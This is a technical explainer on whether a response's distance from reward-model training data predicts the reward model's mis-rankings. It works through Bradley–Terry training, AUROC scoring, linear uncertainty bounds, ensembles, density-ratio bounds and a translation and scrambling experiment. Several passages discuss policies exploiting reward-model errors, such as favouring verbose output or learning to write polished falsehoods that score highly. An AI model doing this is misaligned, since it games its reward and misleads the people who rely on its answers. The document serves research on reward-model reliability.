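# Whether distance from reward-model training data predicts reward-model error

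## Reward models, their ranking errors and how a predictor of error is scored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it to score responses that nobody has compared. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler use is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

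People can compare only a small fraction of the text a policy will write, so the reward model mostly scores text that no person has judged. Some of these scores will be wrong, and one hypothesis is that the errors lie far from the training data. This hypothesis combines three claims: that distance detects a change in the text, that the reward model's average accuracy falls on the changed text, and that distance identifies the individual comparisons the model gets wrong. Only the third would let a developer find individual errors, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

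### Training on comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) released 64,832 of these pairs, all comparing summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

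Nearly everyone turns such labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual form in two steps. Each item has a latent strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives, for a prompt x and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

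$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The network supplies r. Training adjusts its parameters θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and the average runs over the dataset. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73% chance of winning. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller agreed and 1.31 if not.

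Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted probability or the loss, because $(r_1 + c) - (r_2 + c) = r_1 - r_2$. Training therefore doesn't determine the zero point, so developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

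It follows that a single score cannot be wrong, because nothing about a response makes 5 the right score rather than 3. There is, however, a fact, or at least a human verdict, about which of two responses is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, therefore recommends evaluating a reward model on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour instead of reading its raw score as an absolute utility. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, goes further and argues that for later optimisation a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. The relevant error is therefore a mis-ranking, in which the reward model scores the worse response of a pair above the better one. Experiments usually have to treat the preference label as the truth about which response is better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison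 of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, also counts a tie as an error.

A ranking error involves two responses, each with its own distance from the training data. To test whether distance predicts these errors, an experimenter has to combine the two distances into one number, for instance by taking the larger or the average, and the choice may affect the result.

### Why the scored text drifts, and a proposal from 2018

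In RLHF the shift is built into the procedure. The comparisons come from whatever models existed when people made them; in the Reddit project these were early policies, the reference summaries and various baselines. Training then changes the policy precisely so that it scores higher, and its responses move away from those the labellers compared. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this by training on a modified reward,

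$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{RL}$ is the policy in training, $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more likely than it was at the start loses reward. One of the two reasons they gave was to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy alone but still picks extremes, because the response it keeps is by construction the one with the highest score among N.

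The labellers can change as well as the text. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers in the training data. Distance between texts cannot measure this kind of shift.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) treated distribution shift as one of the main obstacles. They were writing about reinforcement-learning agents in general, and their main evidence came from Atari games. They argued that a reward model must be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, because its scores have to steer the agent towards good unvisited states and away from bad ones. But machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions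 only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. Leike and colleagues had no principled solution, but suggested widening the training data to cover all relevant cases, or detecting out-of-distribution inputs so as to "defer to a human operator". Later in the paper, they suggested that the agent defer or fall back on risk-averse decisions when the reward model's uncertainty is large, for example on inputs unlike the training data. They added that the uncertainty estimates available in 2018 were not good enough to do this reliably.

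This kind of deferral helps only if the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption on image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. The tests covered 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network architectures. The easiest case was images of classes the network had never learned, where every answer is wrong by definition. Even then, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector accepts familiar images that the network misclassifies. The share was lower under changes such as blur and altered brightness, and the detector also rejected many images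 that the network had classified correctly. In one example, a brightness factor of 2 reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so about four in five of the images rejected for that change had been classified correctly.

Reward models have no counterpart to the easy case, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. A reward model that ranks unfamiliar pairs at random still gets about half of them right.

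Much of the literature treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors as separate problems. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can also predict errors, but that current metrics largely assess the two abilities independently.

### The candidate predictors

Measuring distance takes an embedding, the vector by which a network represents a prompt and response internally, and a reference set of examples to measure from. The reference set ought to be the reward model's own training data, though it is not in every experiment. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a response's embedding to the closest embedding in the reference set, or the average over the few closest. Mahalanobis distance measures from the centre of the reference set instead and rescales each direction by how much the set varies along it:

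$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

with z the embedding, μ the mean of the reference set and Σ its covariance matrix. A small step in a direction where the training data hardly vary can count for more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot. A close relative of this formula gives the statistical uncertainty of a linear reward model.

Density-based measures use probability instead of geometry. They fit a model of the training text and treat improbable responses as unfamiliar. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues that density need not be lower on unfamiliar data. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence. Zhang defends the ratio of two densities as the principled score. For reward models, that ratio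 is how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the training distribution. The penalty term in the Reddit project is the logarithm of such a ratio, with the supervised model in place of the training distribution.

Ensemble disagreement can be measured without a reference set, by training several reward models that differ in some random respect and taking the standard deviation of their scores for the same response. The arbitrary zero point is a problem here too, because two models whose scores differ by a constant rank every pair identically but appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls each model's scores towards zero.

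The candidate that takes the least computation is the margin, the difference between the two scores in a pair, because it needs only those scores. A small margin means a predicted probability near one half. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the probability a classifier assigns to its chosen answer as the baseline that more complex methods should beat. For a reward model this probability is σ of the absolute margin, so sorting pairs by margin and sorting them by the baseline give the same order. The margin's weakness is that a network can assign high probability to an answer even when the input is meaningless. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. If distance from the training data adds anything to the margin, one would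 expect it to do so on inputs like these.

### Missing knowledge and noisy labels

A reward model can disagree with a label for two quite different reasons. It may have had too little relevant data, and then more data would help; researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. Or the label may be close to a coin toss, and then more data of the same kind would not help. The usual term for the second is aleatoric uncertainty, or simply label noise. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition. Write p for the probability that the first response wins according to one plausible reward model, and let the plausible reward models vary. Then

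$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{label})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

If two equally plausible models both give p as 0.5, the epistemic part is zero and the noise is 0.25. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the epistemic part is about 0.20 and the noise about 0.05. Both cases have the same total, the same average prediction and a zero margin between the averaged scores, but more data could reduce the uncertainty only in the second.

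Distance from the training data can at best predict the epistemic part of a reward model's error. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs from the Reddit summarisation data, one on which annotators split 11 to 11 and one on which they were unanimous. The first pair could be in the densest region of the training set, where any distance measure would indicate a low risk of error.

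Noise on this scale is common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. In the Reddit project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6%, almost exactly the accuracy of the reward models trained on their labels, so those models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

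These figures give a rough estimate of how many recorded errors come from the labels. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better response with the same probability $q$ on every pair. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so agreement of 72.6% implies a $q$ of about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the better response would still disagree with about 16% of single labels. The assumption is crude because some pairs are harder than others, but the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude.

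### Scoring a predictor

Calibration error measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To compute it, an analyst sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If a reward model gives its favoured response an 80% chance of being preferred on a hundred pairs and labellers agree on 70 of them, that bin has a gap of ten points. *RewardUQ* enters each pair twice, once in each order, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. Calibration error can't be computed for a raw distance until someone fits a curve that converts distance into a probability of error.

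A predictor of error can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If a reward model errs on 30% of pairs, a predictor that assigns every pair a 30% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but it does not separate the pairs the model ranks incorrectly from those it ranks correctly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that second ability. It is the probability that the predictor gives a higher value to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen non-error, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.6 to 0.7 is poor and anything below 0.6 is a failure. Their confidence baseline reached 0.82 at spotting errors in a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative, also a two-way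 decision. The classifier's mean confidence on the reviews it got wrong was 74%, so a confidence score can be a poor guide to the chance of error and still separate errors from non-errors fairly well.

The measure closest to practice assumes that people can review only a fixed share of the pairs. The predictor chooses which pairs they review, and its score is the fraction of all errors found in those pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead reports the reward model's accuracy on the samples that would be reviewed last, the half with the lowest uncertainty. It compares this with accuracy on a random half, which any useful method has to beat.

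Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 pairs, half of them near the training data and half far from it. It misranks 25% of the near pairs and 35% of the far pairs.

| | Errors | Correct rankings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near half | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Far half | 175 | 325 | 500 |
| All pairs | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A ten-point drop in accuracy is large, and a study of average accuracy would report it as a clear effect of distance. We can also use the half a pair falls in to predict whether the reward model ranks it wrongly. There are 300 × 700 = 210,000 ways to match an error with a non-error. In 65,625 of them the error is far and the non-error is near, which is the correct order. The order is reversed in 40,625, and the remaining 103,750 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (65,625 + 51,875)/210,000, or about 0.56. Reviewing the whole far half catches 175 of the 300 errors,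 while reviewing 500 pairs at random would catch 150 on average. If reviewers could check only 100 pairs, they would catch an average of 35 errors by choosing at random from the far half, compared with 30 by choosing from all the pairs.

A clear drop in average accuracy can therefore go with weak prediction of single errors. Even if the reward model made no errors on the near half and guessed on the far half, this two-way split would reach an AUROC of only 0.83, because half of the guesses would be right. A finer measure of distance would do better than the split if error also rose with distance inside each half. For someone who only wants to know whether the reward model is doing badly on a whole batch of data, the average is enough. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) formulates that task as averaging the novelty score over a dataset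 and using it to estimate the dataset's error rate.

Label noise lowers the attainable AUROC further. If a reward model truly mis-ranks 200 of 1,000 pairs and 16% of the labels are wrong at random, the analyst will record 296 errors, of which 128 are pairs that the model ranked correctly and the labeller did not. A predictor that flagged exactly the 200 true mis-rankings would score an AUROC of 0.76 against these labels. An AUROC of 0.65 is therefore a better result when each pair has a single label than when several annotators have judged each pair.

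## Why distance from the training data should predict error, and when it need not

The mathematical argument that distance predicts error is easiest to follow in a reward model whose score is linear in the embedding. Most reward models end in a linear layer. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding $z$, and the last layer multiplies $z$ by a parameter vector to give the score $r(z) = \theta^\top z$. Suppose that training adjusts only this last layer, and that some true vector $\theta^*$ would give every response its correct reward. Any error in the score then comes from the difference between the estimate $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

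### The bound for a linear reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey from 2026 that shares its main title with the textbook, Liu, Shi and Sun note that fitting such a model to preference pairs amounts to logistic regression on differences between embeddings. Write $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ for the difference in training pair i, and let

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top,$$

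where λ > 0 sets how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. H is large in directions along which many training pairs differ. The error in the score of z is $(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top z$. Inserting $H^{1/2}H^{-1/2}$ between the two factors and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of two lengths, gives

$$|\hat r(z) - r^*(z)| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}}_{\text{parameter error}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}}_{u(z)}.$$

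The parameter error is one number for the whole model. Only u(z) varies between responses. Computing it requires embeddings but no labels.

The same algebra works for any positive definite matrix, so it does not explain why H is the right one. The reason is that the training pairs keep the parameter error small when H is the yardstick, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved. With the sum in H averaged over the n pairs, the parameter error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

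$$\sqrt{\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where D is the dimension of the embedding, B is the greatest length θ may have, and γ shrinks roughly exponentially as the largest possible score grows. If scores can reach 5, 1/γ is about 150, which makes the guarantee too loose to serve as an error bar. Developers can still use u to put responses in order of risk, because the parameter error is the same for all of them.

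The formula for u has the form of a Mahalanobis distance. For a pair, the error in the gap between the two scores is $(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top(z_1 - z_2)$, so the vector to put into u is the difference between the two embeddings. Since the order of a pair is arbitrary, each training pair supplies both $d_i$ and $-d_i$. These vectors have mean zero and covariance $\frac{1}{n}\sum d_i d_i^\top$. When λ is negligible, u is therefore the Mahalanobis distance of the new difference from the training differences, divided by √n. Because of that division, u shrinks as comparisons are added, while an ordinary Mahalanobis distance approaches a fixed value.

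### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the embeddings differ by (1, 0) in 100 training pairs and by (0, 1) in one pair, and λ = 1. Then H is the diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 2. The uncertainty is 1/√101, or about 0.10, for a new pair that differs by (1, 0), and 1/√2, or about 0.71, for one that differs by (0, 1).

| Difference between the two embeddings | Distance to the nearest training difference | u |
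|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| (5, 0) | 4 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |

Of the three points, (5, 0) is the riskiest by nearest-neighbour distance, but (0, 1) is the riskiest by u, although it appears once in the training set. Density can also mislead. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) compared a density fitted to past inputs with the true uncertainty about a linear reward and found that they did not match. So even where the theory holds, it supports only one particular measure of distance.

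That distance also depends on λ in directions where training data are missing. If no training pair differs along a third axis, u along that axis is 1/√λ, which is 1 when λ = 1 and 10 when λ = 0.01. Along the first axis, u stays at 0.10 in both cases. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 embedding dimensions for several 7-billion-parameter language models, and a preference dataset may barely cover many of those dimensions.

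Two responses with embeddings (3, 10) and (2, 10) are both far out along the thinly covered axis, and each has a u of about 7.1. Their difference is (1, 0), with a u of only 0.10, because any error the model makes along the second axis affects both scores equally and cancels. A comparison between two far responses can therefore still be fairly certain. A difference can also be more uncertain than either response. Responses at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) each have a u of 0.35, but their difference has a u of 0.71. By the triangle inequality, the uncertainty of a difference is never more than the sum of the two separate uncertainties, so a comparison between two near responses is always fairly certain.

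Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose the only two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate, which acts like the arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry model. As λ approaches zero, u for the response (1, 1) grows without bound, while u for the difference never exceeds 1. They suggest subtracting a reference vector, such as the most common embedding in the data, before computing u for single responses.

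Methods in use still often work with single responses. *RewardUQ* computes an uncertainty for each response and widens the predicted gap between two scores in proportion to the sum of their uncertainties. For the responses at (3, 10) and (2, 10), that sum is 14.2. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound of the same form but builds its matrix from the embeddings of single responses instead of differences. In this matrix, a direction counts as well covered if many responses have a large component along it, even when both responses in every pair share that component. With 100 copies of Zhu's pair and λ = 1, the response (1, 1) gets an uncertainty of 0.10 from this matrix and 1.0 from H. The larger figure is the sensible one for a single score, because the comparisons contain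 no information about the first coordinate.

There is one more step from an error in the score to a mis-ranking. The model mis-ranks a pair only if the error in the gap is large enough to reverse the gap's sign. If the uncertainty is roughly Gaussian and m is the estimated gap, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{mis-ranking}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{u(d)}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. What matters is the margin divided by the uncertainty. Multiplying the difference d by five multiplies both m and u by five and leaves the ratio alone. In the table, the pair at (5, 0) has a much less certain score gap than the pair at (1, 0), but exactly the same chance of being in the wrong order. A linear model can thus become steadily less accurate as responses move away without ranking them any worse.

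### Distance and disagreement as one quantity

The same matrix gives the disagreement of an ensemble. Suppose, for simplicity, that each training pair yields a noisy measurement of the score gap, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and that the parameters have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ in each direction. Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian posterior with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. If every head in the ensemble is a draw from this posterior, the variance of their scores for z is

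$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta^\top z) = z^\top H^{-1} z = u(z)^2.$$

In the example, the gaps predicted by a large ensemble of such heads have a standard deviation of 0.10 for (1, 0) and 0.71 for (0, 1). Distance and disagreement are the same quantity here, so neither can predict errors better than the other.

Real preference labels record which response won, not by how much, so the posterior is only approximately Gaussian. Each pair's term in H is also weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, so a pair with an obvious winner counts for less. If the 100 pairs along the first axis all had a margin of 3 and the single pair along the second were a tie, H would have entries of about 5.5 and 1.25. The uncertainties would be 0.43 and 0.89, a twofold difference instead of a sevenfold one. Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* omits these weights from its Bayesian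 linear head because they change whenever the parameters do.

Label noise affects H similarly. The regression formula in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) divides each example's contribution by the variance of its noise. If the 100 measurements along the first axis had a noise variance of 25, they would count as four, and the uncertainty there would be 0.45. A distance that counts examples but ignores label noise makes such a region look safer than it is.

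An ensemble comes from training, not from sampling a posterior, but in the linear case the right kind of training has the same result. Osband and colleagues give a recipe. For each head, add fresh noise to the measurements to get $\tilde y_i$, draw a random vector $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and minimise

$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - \theta^\top d_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2.$$

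The solution is $\theta = H^{-1}\big(\sum_i d_i \tilde y_i + \lambda\tilde\theta\big)$. The noise added to $\tilde y_i$ contributes $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$ to the covariance of the bracketed sum, and the random draw $\tilde\theta$ contributes $\lambda I$, so the sum has covariance $H$. The covariance of the head is then $H^{-1} H H^{-1} = H^{-1}$, as required.

Both sources of randomness are necessary. With neither, every head converges to the same vector and the ensemble never disagrees. If each head trains on a random resample of the data, with a penalty that pulls its parameters to zero, the heads still agree along any axis the data do not cover, which is where u is largest, because they all give that axis a weight of zero. *RewardUQ* uses ensembles in which a penalty pulls each head towards its own random starting point, with no noise on the labels. For a linear head with squared error,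 this would give a covariance of $\lambda H^{-2}$. The standard deviations in the example would become 0.01 and 0.50, which are in the right order but differ by a factor of fifty.

A small ensemble also has sampling error. The standard deviation across five heads typically differs from the true one by about a third. If one pair is 1.5 times as uncertain as another and their errors are independent, a five-head ensemble ranks them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Calculating u directly avoids this problem.

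### What separates the two in deep networks

Training a full reward model changes the embedding as well as the last layer. Separately trained models therefore have different embeddings and can rely on different features of a response. A distance computed in a single embedding does not capture these differences.

Zhang and colleagues defend using a single embedding. They argue that pretraining on huge amounts of text produces embeddings that work for many tasks, while the last layer depends entirely on the preference data, so most of the unreliability should be in the last layer. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer made networks more robust to spurious correlations. Their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant to the bound to cover the part of the true reward that no linear function of the embedding can express. They drop the constant when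 comparing responses. However, the constant is only an upper limit on that part, which may be zero for one response and close to the limit for another.

The link between ensembles and the posterior also weakens when the model is nonlinear. Osband and colleagues state that their recipe then no longer gives exact posterior samples. *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* (2018) makes the stronger claim that adding noise to the targets fails for nonlinear models because it creates conflicts among the parameters. Some exact results hold again for infinitely wide networks, but real networks have finite width. One such result, in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026), equates another novelty measure with ensemble variance.

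A reward model can also fail away from its training data because it has the wrong form. Suppose quality depends on a single feature z, such as length, and the true reward is z − z²/4, which rises until z = 2 and then falls. All the training responses have z between 0 and 1. A linear reward model learns a positive slope and ranks every training pair correctly. If the policy moves to responses with z between 2 and 4, the model ranks every pair of them incorrectly. More training data of the same kind would not fix this, and would make the uncertainty estimate worse, because u and the disagreement between heads would both shrink towards zero while the error remained.

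Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this kind of error in general in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward-model parameters that best fit the training distribution are usually not the ones that best fit the policy's responses, even with unlimited data. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to training pairs whose responses the policy is likely to write.

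Ordinary distance works well in this example. If the training values are spread evenly, a response at z = 3 is nearly nine standard deviations from their mean. But the distance has to be measured for each response, not for the difference between two responses. Responses at 2.5 and 3 differ by only 0.5, which is a common difference in the training set, so a distance based on differences does not flag them, although it is the right measure when the linear model is true. Probably the best theoretical reason to expect distance to outperform disagreement is that distance can flag unfamiliar responses on which every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake.

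### The density-ratio bound

A second argument needs no assumption about linearity. Let p be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, q the distribution the policy produces, and e the learned reward minus the true one. An average over q can be rewritten as an average over p, with each example multiplied by the density ratio q/p. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[e]\big| = \Big|\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\frac{q}{p}\,e\Big]\Big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\Big(\frac{q}{p}\Big)^{2}\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]}.$$

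The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 over the training distribution, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The average error under the policy is therefore at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution times a coefficient that grows with χ². The same steps bound the average absolute error.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove this result as their reward-shift lemma and call the multiplier the coverage coefficient. They also show that this coefficient is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. The coverage coefficient can therefore be large because users' prompts have changed, even if the policy responds to any given prompt as before.

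The bound requires the training distribution to give some probability to everything the policy writes. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible text a probability above zero. The coefficient can still be very large. For example, each word might be a choice between two options, with the models behind the training data picking each option half the time and the policy picking one of them 61% of the time. For one such choice, 1 + χ² is about 1.05, and these values multiply across independent choices. The coefficient is the square root of the product, which is about 11 after 100 words and 113 after 200. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with a training error of 0.1 the bound becomes uninformative after about 97 words.

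The penalty on policy drift in RLHF limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over the policy's responses, rather than $\chi^2$. Because $1 + \chi^2 \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, the coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With a training error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 once the KL divergence passes about 4.6. A developer also cannot compute the bound from preference labels because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, such labels do not directly measure the error in a single score.

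Even a bound that is nearly tight in one case can be loose in another with the same shift. Suppose 99% of training responses are of a familiar kind and 1% are of a rare kind, while the policy writes half of each. The coefficient is about 5. Consider three reward models, each with a root-mean-square training error of about 0.10:

| Error on familiar responses | Error on rare responses | Bound under the policy | Actual average error under the policy |
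|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The density ratio is the same in all three cases. In the second, the reward model scores everything 0.10 too high, which doesn't change any ranking. In the third, the reward model is more accurate on the policy's responses than on the training data. The bound also applies only to an average, so at most it supports the claim that accuracy falls under a shift. It gives no reason to think that the model gets the responses with the highest density ratios wrong.

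Selection is nevertheless a reason to expect larger errors among the far responses. Liu, Shi and Sun stress that optimisation can concentrate on responses whose scores are far too high, even if the reward model is accurate on average. Suppose a prompt has twenty equally good candidate responses, with independent Gaussian errors in their scores. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 for ten responses and 0.71 for the other ten, as in the linear example. The highest-scoring response comes from the ten with the larger standard deviation more than 99% of the time, and its score is on average about 1.1 too high. Distance should therefore predict error better among responses that a policy or a best-of-N procedure has selected than in a random sample.

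Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a linear problem they construct with four possible responses, choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons, n, the estimate uses. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty before choosing makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

### Where the inference from distance to error fails

Both bounds limit the reward model's error on a far response, but the error can still be zero. In the earlier example with matrix entries 101 and 2, suppose the estimated parameters are off by 0.05 in the first coordinate and exactly right in the second, because the single training pair along the second axis happened to be enough. For the well-covered difference (1, 0), the bound and the error are both 0.05. For the thinly covered difference (0, 1), the bound is 0.36 and the error is zero.

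A reward model can make errors close to its training data when two responses are nearly tied. Suppose the estimated parameters are (0.05, 1.4). The near pair, which differs by (1, 0), has a margin of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so the model has a 31% chance of mis-ranking it. The far pair, which differs by (0, 1), has a margin of 1.4 and an uncertainty of 0.71, so the chance is about 2%. Noisy labels raise both recorded error rates. If labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a single label contradicts the reward model's ranking about 49% of the time for the near pair and 22% for the far one. Sorting these pairs by margin therefore predicts which has the higher error rate, whereas sorting by distance gives the wrong order.

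The margin does not reveal errors caused by a bias that labellers share. Suppose they give equal weight to quality and length although only quality matters, and the training set has 1,000 pairs that differ by one unit of quality and 1,000 that differ by one unit of length. Now take a pair in which the better response is 0.2 units better and one unit shorter. The reward model scores the better response 0.8 lower and gives a 69% probability that the worse one is preferred. The uncertainty is only 0.03, so practically every head drawn from the posterior makes the same mistake. More labels from the same people would reduce the uncertainty further without correcting the error. If they also label the test set, the analyst will usually count the mis-ranking as correct. This bias is realistic, since Liu, Shi and Sun list overly verbose outputs among those that score well under a reward model but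 that people judge poorly.

The embedding can also omit information that determines which response is better. Suppose it captures how polished a response is but not whether it is accurate, and labellers always prefer the accurate response. If the more polished response is also the accurate one in 90% of training pairs, the reward model learns to score polish highly and mis-ranks the other 10%. Those pairs have the same embeddings as the rest, so neither a distance in that space nor an ensemble whose heads all use that embedding can identify them. Separately trained models might disagree on them if some had learned to represent accuracy. If the policy then learns to write polished falsehoods, until the more polished response is the inaccurate one in 60% of pairs, the error rate rises from 10% to 60%. The distribution of embeddings stays the same, so distance in that space cannot detect the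 shift, though a density ratio computed on the text itself could.

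## Accuracy on translated and scrambled summaries

To test the link between unfamiliar text and error without computing any distance, an experimenter can alter familiar pairs in a controlled way and measure how accuracy changes. Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early test of this kind at Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had built on DeBERTa, a text-encoding network, using the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues, where the prompt is the post to be summarised.

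In one experiment, the researchers translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish. In the other, they perturbed each word with some probability, by deleting it, replacing it with a random word or inserting one next to it, and raised that probability in steps.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

The translation results, averaged over the three languages, were as follows.

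| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompt lowered it by 2.0. Scrambling the responses also lowered accuracy more than scrambling the prompt did. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than Pikus and colleagues had expected.

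One likely reason is that the two responses share a prompt, so an error caused by a strange prompt largely cancels out of the margin, as in the linear example. Another is that the model's score may depend mostly on how the summary reads and only a little on the post. In either case, a distance computed on the prompt and response together would rise for strange prompts even though the error rate hardly changed.

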